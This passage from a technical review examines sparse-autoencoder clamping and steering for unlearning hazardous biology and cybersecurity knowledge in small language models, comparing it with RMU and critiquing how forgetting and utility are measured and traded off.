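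The two models are hard to compare because their experimental setups differed. For Gemma-2-2B, the team used a public SAE at layer 3 and chose latents by how often they fired on the forget and retain sets. For Gemma 2B, they used their own SAE at layer 9 and chose latents they could clamp without causing errors on the unrelated MMLU questions. Any of these differences could explain why the direction mattered for one model and not the other.

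Results from Gemma-2-2B also provide evidence for disruption. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* describes a method called Refusal Clamp, which uses ten biology latents only as detectors. When one of them fires above a small threshold, the method clamps one other latent, which an automatic labelling system had associated with refusal, to −500. This lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to chance, and accuracy on four unrelated MMLU subjects from 57.1% to 53.5%. Clamping five biology latents to −300 instead lowered the two scores to 29.9% and 55.2%.

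Clamping the refusal latent to a negative value pushes the model away from refusal, so the latent's label can't explain the result. The researchers also searched for a string of text that would make the model answer a biology question correctly, but the clamped model kept producing gibberish, as did a model treated with RMU. The gibberish looks more like a sign of disruption than of lost knowledge of one subject. Still, the refusal latent was not a random choice, and the researchers reported the best settings from their search.

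The strength of the clamp may explain part of the disagreement. At −500, little of the original content remains after rescaling, whatever the direction. Farrell's team used clamps only up to −100 in its main experiments on this model, although several latents could fire on the same token and push the activations further. Moderate clamps may work partly by cancellation, while very strong ones may mostly overwhelm the later layers, but none of these studies compared random and original directions across the whole range of strengths.

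### Cases where zeroing seems to work

A course project on Gemma-2-2B found an apparent counterexample. In each of three runs, it zeroed one latent connected with Harry Potter, at layer 3, 20 or 25. The model then continued prompts that hinted at the books, and GPT-4 graded from 0 to 1 how much knowledge of the series each continuation revealed. The average score fell from 0.177 to about 0.01 in every run.

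The loss on ordinary text also rose sharply, which makes this result hard to interpret. On web text it went from 2.44 to between 2.77 and 2.93, and on computer code from 1.10 to between 1.37 and 1.42. A Harry Potter latent should rarely fire on code, so zeroing it should hardly affect the loss there. The more likely cause is that the project did not add the reconstruction error back. In Farrell's tests, that omission alone raised the loss on web text by more than the increase seen here. Zehavi and colleagues found that leaving the error out hurt performance on text they wanted to preserve even before they removed any latent, so they always edited the original activation instead.

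The project did not report a run with the SAE inserted but no latent zeroed, so poor reconstruction could account for much of the fall in the Harry Potter score. That would also explain why zeroing three different latents, at very different depths, gave nearly the same result. The original score was only 0.177, so a general loss of quality might have been enough to remove the little knowledge the continuations showed.

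Hatua and colleagues also never push a latent below zero, yet their damping raised the loss more on the forget set, which contains facts about TOFU's invented authors, than on the retain set. With their largest SAE on Llama 1B, median perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by about 133 on the forget set and 24 on the retain set. Their experiment differs from Farrell's in the kind of knowledge, the number of latents and the measure of forgetting. Any of these differences could explain why damping seemed to be enough.

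Fine-tuning had only recently added the facts about these authors, so the model might have stored them in a way that is easier to suppress. Zehavi and colleagues' results make this less convincing. They used the same benchmark with models of one to two billion parameters, and subtracted α times the contribution of each selected latent. Setting α = 1 zeroes the latent, and anything larger pushes it below zero. They first tried strengths of 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then refined the best value.

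Ordinary SAEs did poorly in tests by Zehavi and colleagues, who measured the gap between the probability of correct answers on questions the model should still answer and on those it should forget. The largest gap with an ordinary SAE was 0.07 for Qwen, 0.09 for Llama and 0.31 for Gemma. With SAEs trained to separate each author from other text, the gap was between 0.52 and 0.53 in all three models. So recently learned facts are not always easy to suppress, and stronger steering does not make up for latents that respond to too many other things.

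The number of latents could matter more. Farrell's team zeroed one latent, while Hatua's team damped between 50 and 500. Under the squared-displacement formula, if the latents are independent and equally influential and each fires at 3, zeroing 59 of them has about the same effect as clamping one to −20, because 59 × 3² = 531 and 23² = 529. Zeroing many latents could therefore replace a negative clamp. But in the SAE that Farrell's team used for Gemma-2-2B, about 59 latents are active on an average token, so zeroing that many could remove nearly everything the latents contribute. If the cancellation explanation is right, zeroing fewer latents might be enough, provided they carried most of the information about the subject.

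How forgetting is measured probably explains some of the difference too. Perplexity can rise sharply while the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. Farrell's test requires the model to choose a wrong option, which is a much stricter requirement when the correct option starts with a probability above 0.99. Hatua's results show that damping makes the facts less probable, but not that the model would fail questions about them.

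Setting a latent to zero might also stop a model from bringing up a subject while leaving it able to recognise a correct statement about it, which would make unlearning tests easier to pass when they grade only what the model writes. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that ablating a single French-specific latent in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU performance intact. The Harry Potter project graded only what the model wrote, whereas the bat question asked the model to pick out the correct answer from a list. Asking the same biology questions with and without answer options, with the same latents set to zero, would test this explanation.

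## How forgetting and utility are measured

Loss and multiple-choice accuracy can give different estimates of how much a model has forgotten. Results also differ between measures of lost utility, and between formulas that combine forgetting and utility into one score.

### Accuracy on WMDP

The simplest measure of forgetting is the share of WMDP questions that the model answers correctly. Experimenters usually aim to reduce it to 25%, the score expected from guessing. On the 1,273 biology questions, a guessing model's score has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1273), or 1.2 percentage points, so two guessing models could easily score 23% and 27%.

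The score before steering also includes lucky guesses. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2B answers 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly, or 44.0%. If it knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest at random, its score would be k + (1 − k)/4, which makes k about 25%. On that assumption, about 322 of its correct answers come from knowledge and 238 from guessing. When steering turns a right answer into a wrong one, the experimenter can't tell whether the model lost knowledge or just guessed differently.

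### The 24-ordering filter

To test only knowledge that a model clearly has, Farrell and colleagues ask each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders. They keep the question only if the unmodified model answers correctly every time. If a model always chose option A, it would be right in only 6 of the 24 orders, so no question would pass, and if it guessed at random, a question would almost never pass.

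Gemma 2B passes the test on 172 of the 1,273 biology questions. For the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, Muhamed and colleagues kept 522 of the biology questions and 275 of the 1,987 computer security questions. Farrell's paper gives the biology count for this model as 1,522 of 1,273, which is evidently a misprint.

The steered model's score is the percentage of kept questions it still answers correctly. The unmodified model therefore starts at 100%, while guessing still gives about 25%. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against pooling such scores with accuracy on the full benchmark. For example, Muhamed's best result of 29.64% is about 155 correct answers out of 522, whereas the five-latent clamp at −300 scored 29.9% on the full test, which is 380 correct answers out of 1,273.

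With the filter, a score starts at 100% and can only stay there or fall, so even an edit that merely adds noise to the model's answers looks like forgetting. In raw accuracy, new lucky answers would offset some of those lost to noise. The filter also discards questions on which the model has partial knowledge. Gemma 2B answered 560 questions correctly in the ordinary test, but only 172 questions passed the filter, so at least 388 of its correct answers don't count. Gemma-2-2B kept 522 questions, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable because each is tested on a different set.

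### Loss on the forget set

Hatua and colleagues measure forgetting without answer options, by how much an edit raises the loss on the forget set:

Δ_forget = L_F(M') − L_F(M)

Here L_F is the average loss on the forget set, M is the original model and M' is the edited one. Δ_retain is the same difference computed on the retain set.

Loss has no natural target like the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. A model that had never trained on TOFU's invented authors would have some finite loss on text about them, and an edit that pushes the loss above that level makes the model predict the text worse than if it had never seen it. Hatua's team did not use such a model as a reference. They caution that adversarial prompts might still recover the facts even when the loss is higher.

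### Measures of utility

Farrell's team also applied the 24-ordering filter to four MMLU subjects: high school US history, high school geography, college computer science and human aging. They chose subjects unrelated to biology and left out those on which the model did poorly, such as abstract algebra. The filter kept 97 questions for Gemma 2B and 300 for Gemma-2-2B. Muhamed's team kept 305 for Gemma-2-2B. Other researchers report accuracy on all 57 MMLU subjects, which is a much broader test but includes many questions that small models can only guess at.

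Farrell's other measure of utility, added loss on web text, covers far more kinds of writing than MMLU does, but averaging can hide large damage to a small share of tokens. If a clamp adds 2 to the loss on 1% of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises by only 0.02. On the affected tokens, though, the probability of the correct next token falls to about 14% of what it was.

Farrell's comparison of SAE clamping with RMU on Gemma-2-2B gave opposite results on these two measures. At similar levels of suppression, clamping reduced filtered MMLU accuracy more than RMU did but increased loss on web text less. This may be because a static clamp acts only on tokens where a selected latent fires, while RMU changes weights that process every token. The paper concludes that clamping's side effects are similar to or larger than RMU's, a conclusion that gives more weight to MMLU. Someone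 who cared mainly about ordinary prose might conclude the opposite.

In MT-Bench, a language model grades another model's free-text answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10. In Muhamed's tests, Gemma-2-2B scored 7.36 unmodified and 7.78 with Muhamed's own method, a gated clamp. The reported variance over five runs is 0.16. If this is variance in the strict sense, the standard deviation is 0.4, and the apparent improvement is about the size of ordinary variation between runs.

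Ashuach and colleagues evaluate the text a model generates about the suppressed subject. They give the model 100 harmless openings for each domain, such as the start of a sentence about how antiviral drugs work, and let it continue each one for up to 50 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 then rates each continuation from 0 to 2 on fluency and on how clearly it deals with the intended concept. In addition to MMLU, *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

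### Combining forgetting and utility

An experimenter who tries many steering settings needs a rule for choosing among them. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues tested each SAE at 16 settings, combining 10 or 20 latents, two thresholds for selecting latents and four clamps from −25 to −200. To limit side effects, they kept only the settings with filtered MMLU accuracy above 0.99, then reported the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among them. Muhamed's team used nearly the same rule to compare methods.

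The limit allows a setting at most three errors on Muhamed's 305 MMLU questions. Three errors in 305 are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so a setting that passes may have nearly three times the permitted error rate on similar questions. Choosing the lowest of up to 16 scores also favours settings that were lucky on the test questions. Computing the final score on a separate set of questions would remove this bias.

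*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* multiplies forgetting by retained utility instead. It first calculates how much of the model's above-chance accuracy survives. If a is the original accuracy and a' the accuracy after editing, retention is

R = min(1, max(ε, a' − 0.25) / max(ε, a − 0.25))

where ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. The combined score, which the paper calls alignment, is

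Alignment = R_good × (1 − R_bad)

R_good is retention on the four MMLU subjects, which are unfiltered here, and R_bad is retention on WMDP-Bio. An unmodified model scores 0 because it still has all its WMDP-Bio knowledge, and a model that guesses on every question scores about 0 because it has lost its MMLU knowledge too.

The Refusal Clamp has the highest score in the paper. It lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.5860 to 0.2718, so R_bad is 0.0218/0.3360, or 0.065. The paper gives R_good as 0.880, so the score is 0.880 × (1 − 0.065) = 0.823.

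The printed MMLU accuracies give a slightly higher R_good than the printed one. Accuracy fell from 0.5710 to 0.5352, which makes R_good 0.2852/0.3210, or about 0.888, and would raise the alignment score to 0.831. The retention printed for the five-latent clamp is too low by a similar amount. An original accuracy of about 0.574 would produce both printed figures, so the researchers may have used a slightly different baseline.

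This discrepancy doesn't change the order of the methods, but RMU's alignment score of 0.807 is only 0.016 below the Refusal Clamp's. Chance variation in the Refusal Clamp's WMDP result alone gives its alignment score a standard error of about 0.03, so the paper does not establish which of the two is better by this measure.

Hatua's team divides one change in loss by the other. Their selectivity ratio is

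S = (Δ_forget + ε) / (Δ_retain + ε)

with ε = 0.00001. A value above 1 means that the edit harms the forget set more than the retain set. Averaged over layers, their largest SAE on Llama 1B reached 6.06. The ratio gives no information about the size of the effect. An edit that adds 0.06 to the forget loss and 0.01 to the retain loss scores 6 while suppressing almost nothing. One that adds 3 and 1 scores only 3. If an edit happens to lower the retain loss, the ratio usually turns negative, although the result is better than if the retain loss had risen.

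Ashuach's team takes a harmonic mean of five quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

Overall = HM(100 − U, R, M, 50F, 50C)

U is WMDP accuracy, R is accuracy on harmless questions from the same field, M is full MMLU accuracy, and F and C are the fluency and concept scores. A harmonic mean falls sharply if any one of its terms is low, so excellent forgetting can't make up for incoherent text.

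But this formula doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing, and an unmodified model can outscore the unlearning methods. On computer security, the unmodified Gemma-2-2B scored 52.57 overall, while the best of the three unlearning methods scored 49.02. The original model answered only 33.9% of the WMDP-Cyber questions correctly, so 100 − U started at 66.1 and could rise only to 75 if the model guessed. The other four terms could fall by much more. The result mostly shows that Gemma-2-2B already had little measurable knowledge of the subject. Karvonen's team found the same problem when choosing tests for *SAEBench*, as Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets.

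### Ranking the same settings

*Don't Forget It!* reports the accuracies needed to try simplified versions of all four rules. In the table below, the harmonic mean has only two terms, 100 − U and MMLU accuracy, and a ratio of accuracy drops replaces Hatua's ratio of losses. The last column applies the 99% limit to raw MMLU accuracy instead of filtered accuracy.

| Setting | WMDP-Bio | MMLU, four subjects | Alignment | Harmonic mean | Ratio of drops | Keeps 99% of MMLU accuracy |
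|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modification | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 | 48.0 | Undefined | Yes |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 | 63.0 | −21.9 | Yes |
| Five biology latents at −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 | 61.8 | 14.9 | No |
| Refusal Clamp at −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 | 61.7 | 8.8 | No |

Of the three methods, the Refusal Clamp ranks first by alignment and last by harmonic mean, though its harmonic mean is almost level with the five-latent clamp's. RMU ranks first under the 99% limit because both clamps fail to meet it. By the ratio of drops, the five-latent clamp ranks first and RMU ranks last, with a negative score because its MMLU accuracy rose slightly. Whether steering beats RMU can therefore depend entirely on the formula.

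Karvonen and colleagues argue against merging *SAEBench*'s eight measures into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. The same objection applies to merging forgetting and utility, whose weights could reasonably differ between a hospital's chatbot and a public model with strict biosecurity rules. Farrell's and Muhamed's teams both plot forgetting against utility for every setting, which lets readers apply their own weights.

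The rules also differ in how they treat a model that is consistently wrong. If a model confidently chose a wrong option on every WMDP question, as Gemma 2B did on the bat question, its accuracy would be 0%. *SAEBench*'s rule would rank that above 25%, as would the harmonic mean, since 100 − U would be 100 instead of 75. The alignment score counts any accuracy at or below 25% as complete forgetting.

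A score far below chance is a sign that the correct answer still affects the model's output, and a person who noticed the pattern could rule out whatever the model chose. Accuracy in a single order of the options can't distinguish guessing from always choosing the same letter, because a model that always answers A also scores about 25% if the correct letters are evenly spread. Reporting which option the model chooses in each of the 24 orders would distinguish these cases. A guessing model's choices would scatter, a model biased towards one letter would keep choosing that letter, and a consistently wrong model would keep choosing the same wrong answer whatever its letter.

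### Answering without the knowledge

Some WMDP questions can be answered with little knowledge of biology. Farrell's team found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP-Bio questions, so always choosing it would score almost as well as Gemma 2B, which scored 44.0%. Options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear, and Gemma 2B tends to choose them regardless of the other options. It even chose "All of the above" when the team moved that option to the top of the list.

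The 24-ordering filter doesn't remove these shortcuts, because the longest option is the longest in every order. Farrell's team tested this by deleting the question and showing Gemma 2B only the options. Of the 172 questions that had passed the filter, the model answered 39 correctly in all 24 orders and 72 correctly in at least 20.

If steering removed all of Gemma 2B's biology knowledge but left its shortcuts intact, the model would still get those 39 questions right, plus about 33 of the other 133 by guessing, for a score of about 42%. An experimenter who took 25% as the sign of complete forgetting might then keep increasing the clamp after the knowledge had gone, until the model could no longer handle biology questions at all.

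A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be using knowledge of the subject. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that saw only the options. Some relied on shallow cues, but others recalled relevant facts, noticed false statements or worked out what the question must have been. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore counts a question as flawed only if strong models can answer it from the options and their guess at the missing question is wrong. Gemma 2B is far smaller than the models in that test, and it seems to rely on a shallow cue when it chooses "All of the above", but some of its 39 answers may still depend on knowledge of biology.

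The computer security questions have similar weaknesses. One asks for the purpose of a software option called "max_len", and the correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined questions on which an attack on an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B changed its accuracy. The correct option was the longest in 52% of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, compared with 14% of the 7 where it fell. With so few questions, this is only a hint that some of what looks like recovered knowledge may be better test-taking.

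*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a study of removing hazardous text from training data, introduced two subsets of WMDP-Bio to reduce the problem. One keeps multiple-choice questions that are harder to answer by shortcuts. The other uses a cloze format, in which the model never sees a list of options to compare. Testing SAE-steered models on both subsets would show how much of the measured forgetting depends on the original format.

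### Damage that the utility tests miss

History and geography questions don't test harmless biology, where a biology clamp is most likely to do damage. Of the four usual MMLU subjects, only human aging is close to biology. In Muhamed's results, both SAE methods kept 100% accuracy on history, geography and computer science, so all their errors were in human aging, where the static clamp scored 96.47% and the gated one 97.62%. Those scores reflect only two or three wrong answers, but human aging is where one would expect side effects to appear first. Averaging over the four subjects gives overall scores of 99.03% and 99.34%, which pass the limit.

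When the target was computer security, Muhamed's team replaced the computer science questions with biology questions. This avoids penalising a method for suppressing knowledge close to its target, but it also removes the subject most likely to show unintended damage. Ashuach's team tested each method on harmless questions from the same field as the target and reported those scores separately from the full MMLU scores.

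The choice of retain set can also bias a comparison. *Don't Forget It!* trained RMU to preserve activations on Wikipedia text, but chose its SAE latents by contrasting hazardous biology with harmless biology. RMU therefore had no examples of biology to preserve. The researchers acknowledge that this may slightly inflate their SAE method's results on subjects such as human aging.

Multiple-choice tests are also a poor measure of how well a model writes. In Muhamed's comparison, a fine-tuning method called SCRUB kept 99.35% of filtered MMLU accuracy, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.36 to 6.09. Ashuach's team found a similar gap when they used RMU to suppress Llama-3.1-8B's knowledge of biology. Full MMLU accuracy fell only from 61.15% to 59.50%, while fluency on biology prompts fell from 1.24 to 0.56 out of 2.

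Measured forgetting can differ just as much depending on the test in free text. Muhamed's team also used MUSE, a benchmark that tests separately whether a model can reproduce a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about it. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on BBC news articles and then tried to suppress some of them. RMU reduced the score for word-for-word recall slightly more than the gated clamp did (54.6% against 44.2%), but it reduced the score for answering questions far less (9.8% against 98.5%).

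Scores from a language-model judge fill part of this gap, but they don't measure factual accuracy. Ashuach's instructions for rating fluency tell the judge to ignore relevance and informativeness, and the concept score measures only how strongly the subject is present in the text. A steered model that wrote fluent but false paragraphs about viruses could get full marks on both.

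## How utility falls as steering gets stronger

Each steering coefficient gives one measure of forgetting and one of lost utility. Plotting these pairs for several coefficients produces a trade-off curve, which shows how much more utility the model loses with each further gain in forgetting.

### The trade-off curve

Each curve shows how forgetting and utility change as the steering coefficient varies, with the model, SAE, layer, selected latents and test questions held fixed. Weak steering preserves nearly all of the model's utility, but also nearly all of the unwanted knowledge. Stronger steering causes more forgetting and usually lowers utility. Selecting different latents or a different layer gives a new curve.

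Comparing two methods at the same coefficient is uninformative, because −100 can have a mild effect with one method and ruin the model with the other. Researchers usually fix one measure, such as MMLU accuracy at 99%, and compare how much the model forgets under each method. One method Pareto-dominates another if it causes more forgetting at every level of utility. Muhamed and colleagues report that their gated clamp Pareto-dominates RMU, static clamping and two other methods on both WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber. Their plots include only settings that kept MMLU accuracy above 95%, so the finding applies only where little utility is lost.

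Two curves can also run close together when steering is weak and separate as it gets stronger. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) varied the strength of several unlearning methods on three model architectures. The methods differed little at low levels of forgetting, but gradient ascent lost utility fastest as forgetting increased, which a comparison at one weak setting would not have shown.

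A curve from a single run is also noisy. Zehavi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, including fine-tuning the original model, five times for each method and averaged the five curves.

### Touched prompts and the damage to each

A rough approximation separates what the coefficient controls from what it doesn't. Call a prompt "touched" if the intervention changes the model's activations on it. Then

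forgetting ≈ p_F · e_F(c)

utility cost ≈ p_R · e_R(c)

Here p_F and p_R are the shares of forget and retain prompts that the intervention touches, and e_F(c) and e_R(c) are the average drops in accuracy on those prompts when the clamp is −c.

Suppose a model answers every retain question correctly before steering, and a strong clamp reduces it to guessing among four options on every question the clamp touches. Accuracy on those questions falls from 100% to 25%, a drop of 75 points. If the clamp touches 20% of the retain questions, overall accuracy falls by 0.20 × 75 = 15 points. If it touches 5%, overall accuracy falls by 3.75 points. The coefficient changes only the damage per touched prompt, while the share of prompts touched depends on the choice of latents and on any gate that controls when the clamp is applied.

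A limit on lost utility restricts the coefficient more when the clamp touches more retain questions. If an experimenter accepts a loss of 1 point, accuracy on the touched questions can fall by only 5 points when the clamp touches 20% of retain questions, but by 20 points when it touches 5%. If the clamp touches less than about 1.3% (1/75), the experimenter can make it as strong as they like, provided that accuracy on the touched questions doesn't fall below chance.

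The numbers in the next table are invented. The clamp affects 90% of forget questions, and damage to affected questions follows an S-shaped curve, e(c) = 75/(1 + exp(−(c − m)/s)), where the clamp value is −c. Forget questions have m = 20 and s = 4, so they lose half of the 75 points at −20. Retain questions have m = 60 and s = 10, so they lose half at −60.

| Clamp | Points lost on forget questions | Points lost on retain questions, 20% touched | Points lost on retain questions, 5% touched |
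|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| −20 | 33.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| −30 | 62.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| −60 | 67.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| −100 | 67.5 | 14.7 | 3.7 |

In this example, strengthening the clamp from −30 to −100 adds about 5 points of forgetting. It lowers utility by another 14 points if the clamp affects 20% of retain questions, but by only 3.5 if it affects 5%. The useful range lies between the strength at which forget questions fail and the strength at which affected retain questions fail. If both failed at the same strength, this range would not exist, and utility would be protected only to the extent that the clamp affects a smaller share of retain questions than of forget questions.

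For a fixed prompt, the steering coefficient doesn't change the share of tokens the clamp modifies. The encoder reads the activations before the edit, so the same tokens trigger the clamp at any strength. But when the model generates a long answer, stronger steering changes the text, which can change how often the clamp acts later in the answer.

The approximation is less accurate for static clamping because the clamp can change one token in a prompt or fifty. If firings were independent, a latent that fires on 0.5% of ordinary tokens would fire at least once in 39% of 100-token questions, and at least one of ten such latents would fire in 99% of them. Latents fire in clusters, so the real shares are lower. A static clamp on many latents may still change at least one token in most long prompts, and the number of tokens changed then matters more than whether any changed. Extra latents can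 also make the change to a token larger, so they may increase both the share of prompts affected and the damage.

Zehavi and colleagues prove a related result for an edit that subtracts α times the contribution of each selected latent. On background text, this edit moves activations by an average distance of at most α times the sum of the selected latents' average contributions. Doubling α doubles the distance on both background text and the text to be forgotten, so only a better choice of latents improves the ratio between the two distances. The result does not limit how much the model's answers change.

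### Sweeps of static clamping

Farrell and colleagues traced these curves for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. They clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at layer 3 to −1, −10, −50 or −100. They compared the results with those of RMU at three target lengths, three weights for its retain loss and three layers.

At similar levels of forgetting, clamping lowered MMLU accuracy more than RMU did but raised the loss on web text less. Clamping 10 latents raised this loss less than clamping 20 or 50, but the number of latents made no clear difference to the MMLU results.

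The two measures of lost utility may give different results because they aggregate damage differently. A clamp that affects 0.5% of tokens barely changes the average loss, but it could affect 39% of 100-token questions, and one badly damaged token may be enough to change an answer. RMU's altered weights might instead make every prediction slightly worse. That would raise the average loss but change few answers, because the test includes only questions that the original model got right in all 24 orders.

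Biology latents may also fire more often on academic questions than on most web pages, because academic questions have more in common with biology questions. Some of the selected latents may respond to the multiple-choice format, and Farrell's team screened for such latents in another selection procedure. All these explanations are guesses, because the paper does not report how often the clamped latents fired on MMLU questions and on web text. The encoder's output would be enough to measure this.

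Muhamed and colleagues later repeated static clamping on the same model with a wider sweep. They tried five thresholds for selecting latents, five numbers of latents from 5 to 50, and six clamp values from −10 to −500, for 150 combinations in all. The table gives the setting that suppressed the most knowledge within their 99% limit on MMLU accuracy.

| Subject | Best static clamp | WMDP accuracy, static clamp | WMDP accuracy, RMU |
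|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5 latents at −200 | 59.22% | 50.00% |
| Computer security | 10 latents at −500 | 52.73% | 88.00% |

RMU did better than static clamping on biology but much worse on computer security. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RMU did badly on computer security because it had less forget-set text to learn from. So static clamping does not always have a worse trade-off than RMU, even on a single model.

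Both static clamps left a lot of knowledge in place. If the clamp had reduced accuracy from 100% to chance (25%) on every question it affected, a score of 59.22% would mean that it affected about 54% of the biology questions, because (100 − 59.22)/75 = 0.54. The same calculation gives 63% for computer security. The clamps may instead have affected nearly all the questions, but often too weakly to change the model's answer. The scores alone don't show which happened. Removing more knowledge would require latents that cover more of the subject in the first case and stronger steering in the second.

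The best clamp for biology was not the strongest one in the sweep, presumably because stronger clamps lowered MMLU accuracy too much. Another of Muhamed's experiments supports this explanation. Static clamps beyond −100 on 20 or 30 latents, chosen by a different rule, suppressed biology effectively but also lowered MMLU accuracy. The clamp at −200 may have been usable because it was applied to only five latents. For computer security, the best clamp was the strongest one tested, so an even stronger one might have done better. The retain questions in that test covered history, geography, biology and ageing, and may rarely activate latents for computer security.

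The 99% limit may rule out a lot of forgetting. In *Don't Forget It!*, clamping five latents at −300 brought WMDP-Bio accuracy close to chance and lowered MMLU by 1.9 points. That experiment used other latents and unfiltered questions, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that allowing slightly more damage could make much more suppression possible.

### The cost of strong steering in other uses

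Researchers have also used SAE latents to add a behaviour to a model. They often steer the model at every token of every prompt, so the loss of utility directly measures the damage per steered prompt.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on layer 6 and looked for latents that fired while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They clamped one of these, latent 22373, to a positive value and added the reconstruction error back. The refusal rates in the table come from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts.

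| Clamp | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
| 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 58.62% | 60.11% | 69.98% |
| 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 53.82% | 35.56% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by about 5 percentage points and lowered MMLU accuracy by almost 23. The model kept 77% of its above-chance MMLU accuracy at 10 but only 25% at 12. An experimenter who had tested only 10 could easily have underestimated how much accuracy the model would lose at a slightly higher clamp.

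O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the benchmark questions, so refusing to answer does not explain the lost points. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including harmless subjects such as mathematics, and the steered model chose option C far more often than any other. Clamping a latent for Western philosophy sometimes lowered the scores even more, so the loss is not specific to steering refusal. The team also steered refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, where a clamp of only 2.5 lowered MMLU accuracy from 67.95% to 59.09% and GSM8K accuracy from 78.85% to 60.65%.

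The same pattern appeared in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 latents related to social bias and politics, with steering factors from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range in both directions. Results on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, were similar. All 29 latents had roughly the same safe range, which suggests that the strength of the steering mattered more than the subject of the latent. The experiment added a constant vector instead of clamping, and its steering factor is not on the same scale as the clamps used on Gemma, but it is still useful evidence that strong negative steering can reduce utility.

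Some evidence suggests that larger models tolerate steering better. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool that picks several latents and their strengths from a description of the desired behaviour. They used 14 behaviours and 171 MMLU questions. Average accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 85.5% to 73.4% on a 70-billion-parameter one. The tool changed the two models' behaviour by similar amounts, but the smaller model kept about 54% of its above-chance accuracy and the larger about 80%.

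Behaviours differed widely around those averages. On the 8B model, steering towards concise answers left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering towards an educational style reduced it to 24.7%. Auto Steer produced only one strength for each behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether weaker steering would have kept most of the effect with a smaller loss of accuracy.

An independent experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct searched more directly for the best steering strength. The goal was to make the model mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer by adding the decoder direction of one layer-15 latent. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency. Weak steering changed almost nothing. When the added vector was about half the typical length of the layer's activation vectors, the model began to mention the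 tower but became less fluent. Stronger steering made it stop mentioning the tower and write repetitive nonsense. The best coefficient in the sweep gave scores of only about 0.75 for mentioning the tower and 1.0 for fluency.

The usable range also depended on the prompt. When someone asked the model who it was, a coefficient of 8 worked and 11 produced gibberish. When someone asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 worked. No single coefficient suited both prompts, so a given coefficient will usually steer some prompts in a test set too weakly and others too strongly.

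The activation norm in Gemma-2-2B at layer 3 is estimated at roughly 76. If the critical point there were also half the norm, the clamp for a single latent would be about −38. This is consistent with the biology results, where useful suppression and serious side effects both appeared somewhere between −10 and −200. But the calculation extrapolates from one latent in a different model, steered for a different purpose, so it is at best a starting point for a search.

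### Why the curve is flat, then steep, then flat again

As steering gets stronger, the model's answer to a single multiple-choice question, such as the one about bats, changes suddenly once the correct option loses its lead over the others. Accuracy on a whole test falls as more questions reach this point. The fall is sudden if the leads are similar across questions and gradual if they vary widely.

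Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified language model in which steering changes every token's logit in proportion to the coefficient α. The steering vector is the average activation on text with a concept minus the average on text without it. After steering, the probability of a next token z is proportional to

p_0(z) · exp(α · M(z))

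Here p_0(z) is the token's original probability. M(z) is its average log-probability after text with the concept, minus the same average after text without it. A token gains probability while its M(z) is above the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As α grows, probability moves to tokens with high M, so this average rises and passes the M(z) of one token after another. Most tokens therefore become more likely at first and then less likely, until only the tokens with the highest M are left.

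This could explain the narrow usable range. At moderate strengths, many tokens related to the concept are likely, so the model can still write varied text about it. At high strengths, only a few tokens remain likely, and with a negative α these are the tokens with the lowest M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found support for their predictions in eleven real language models, but they did not study clamped SAE latents, and in a real transformer the logits do not keep changing in proportion to the steering strength. The repetitive text about the Eiffel Tower and Phi-3 Mini's preference for option C resemble this collapse, but nobody has shown that they have the same cause.

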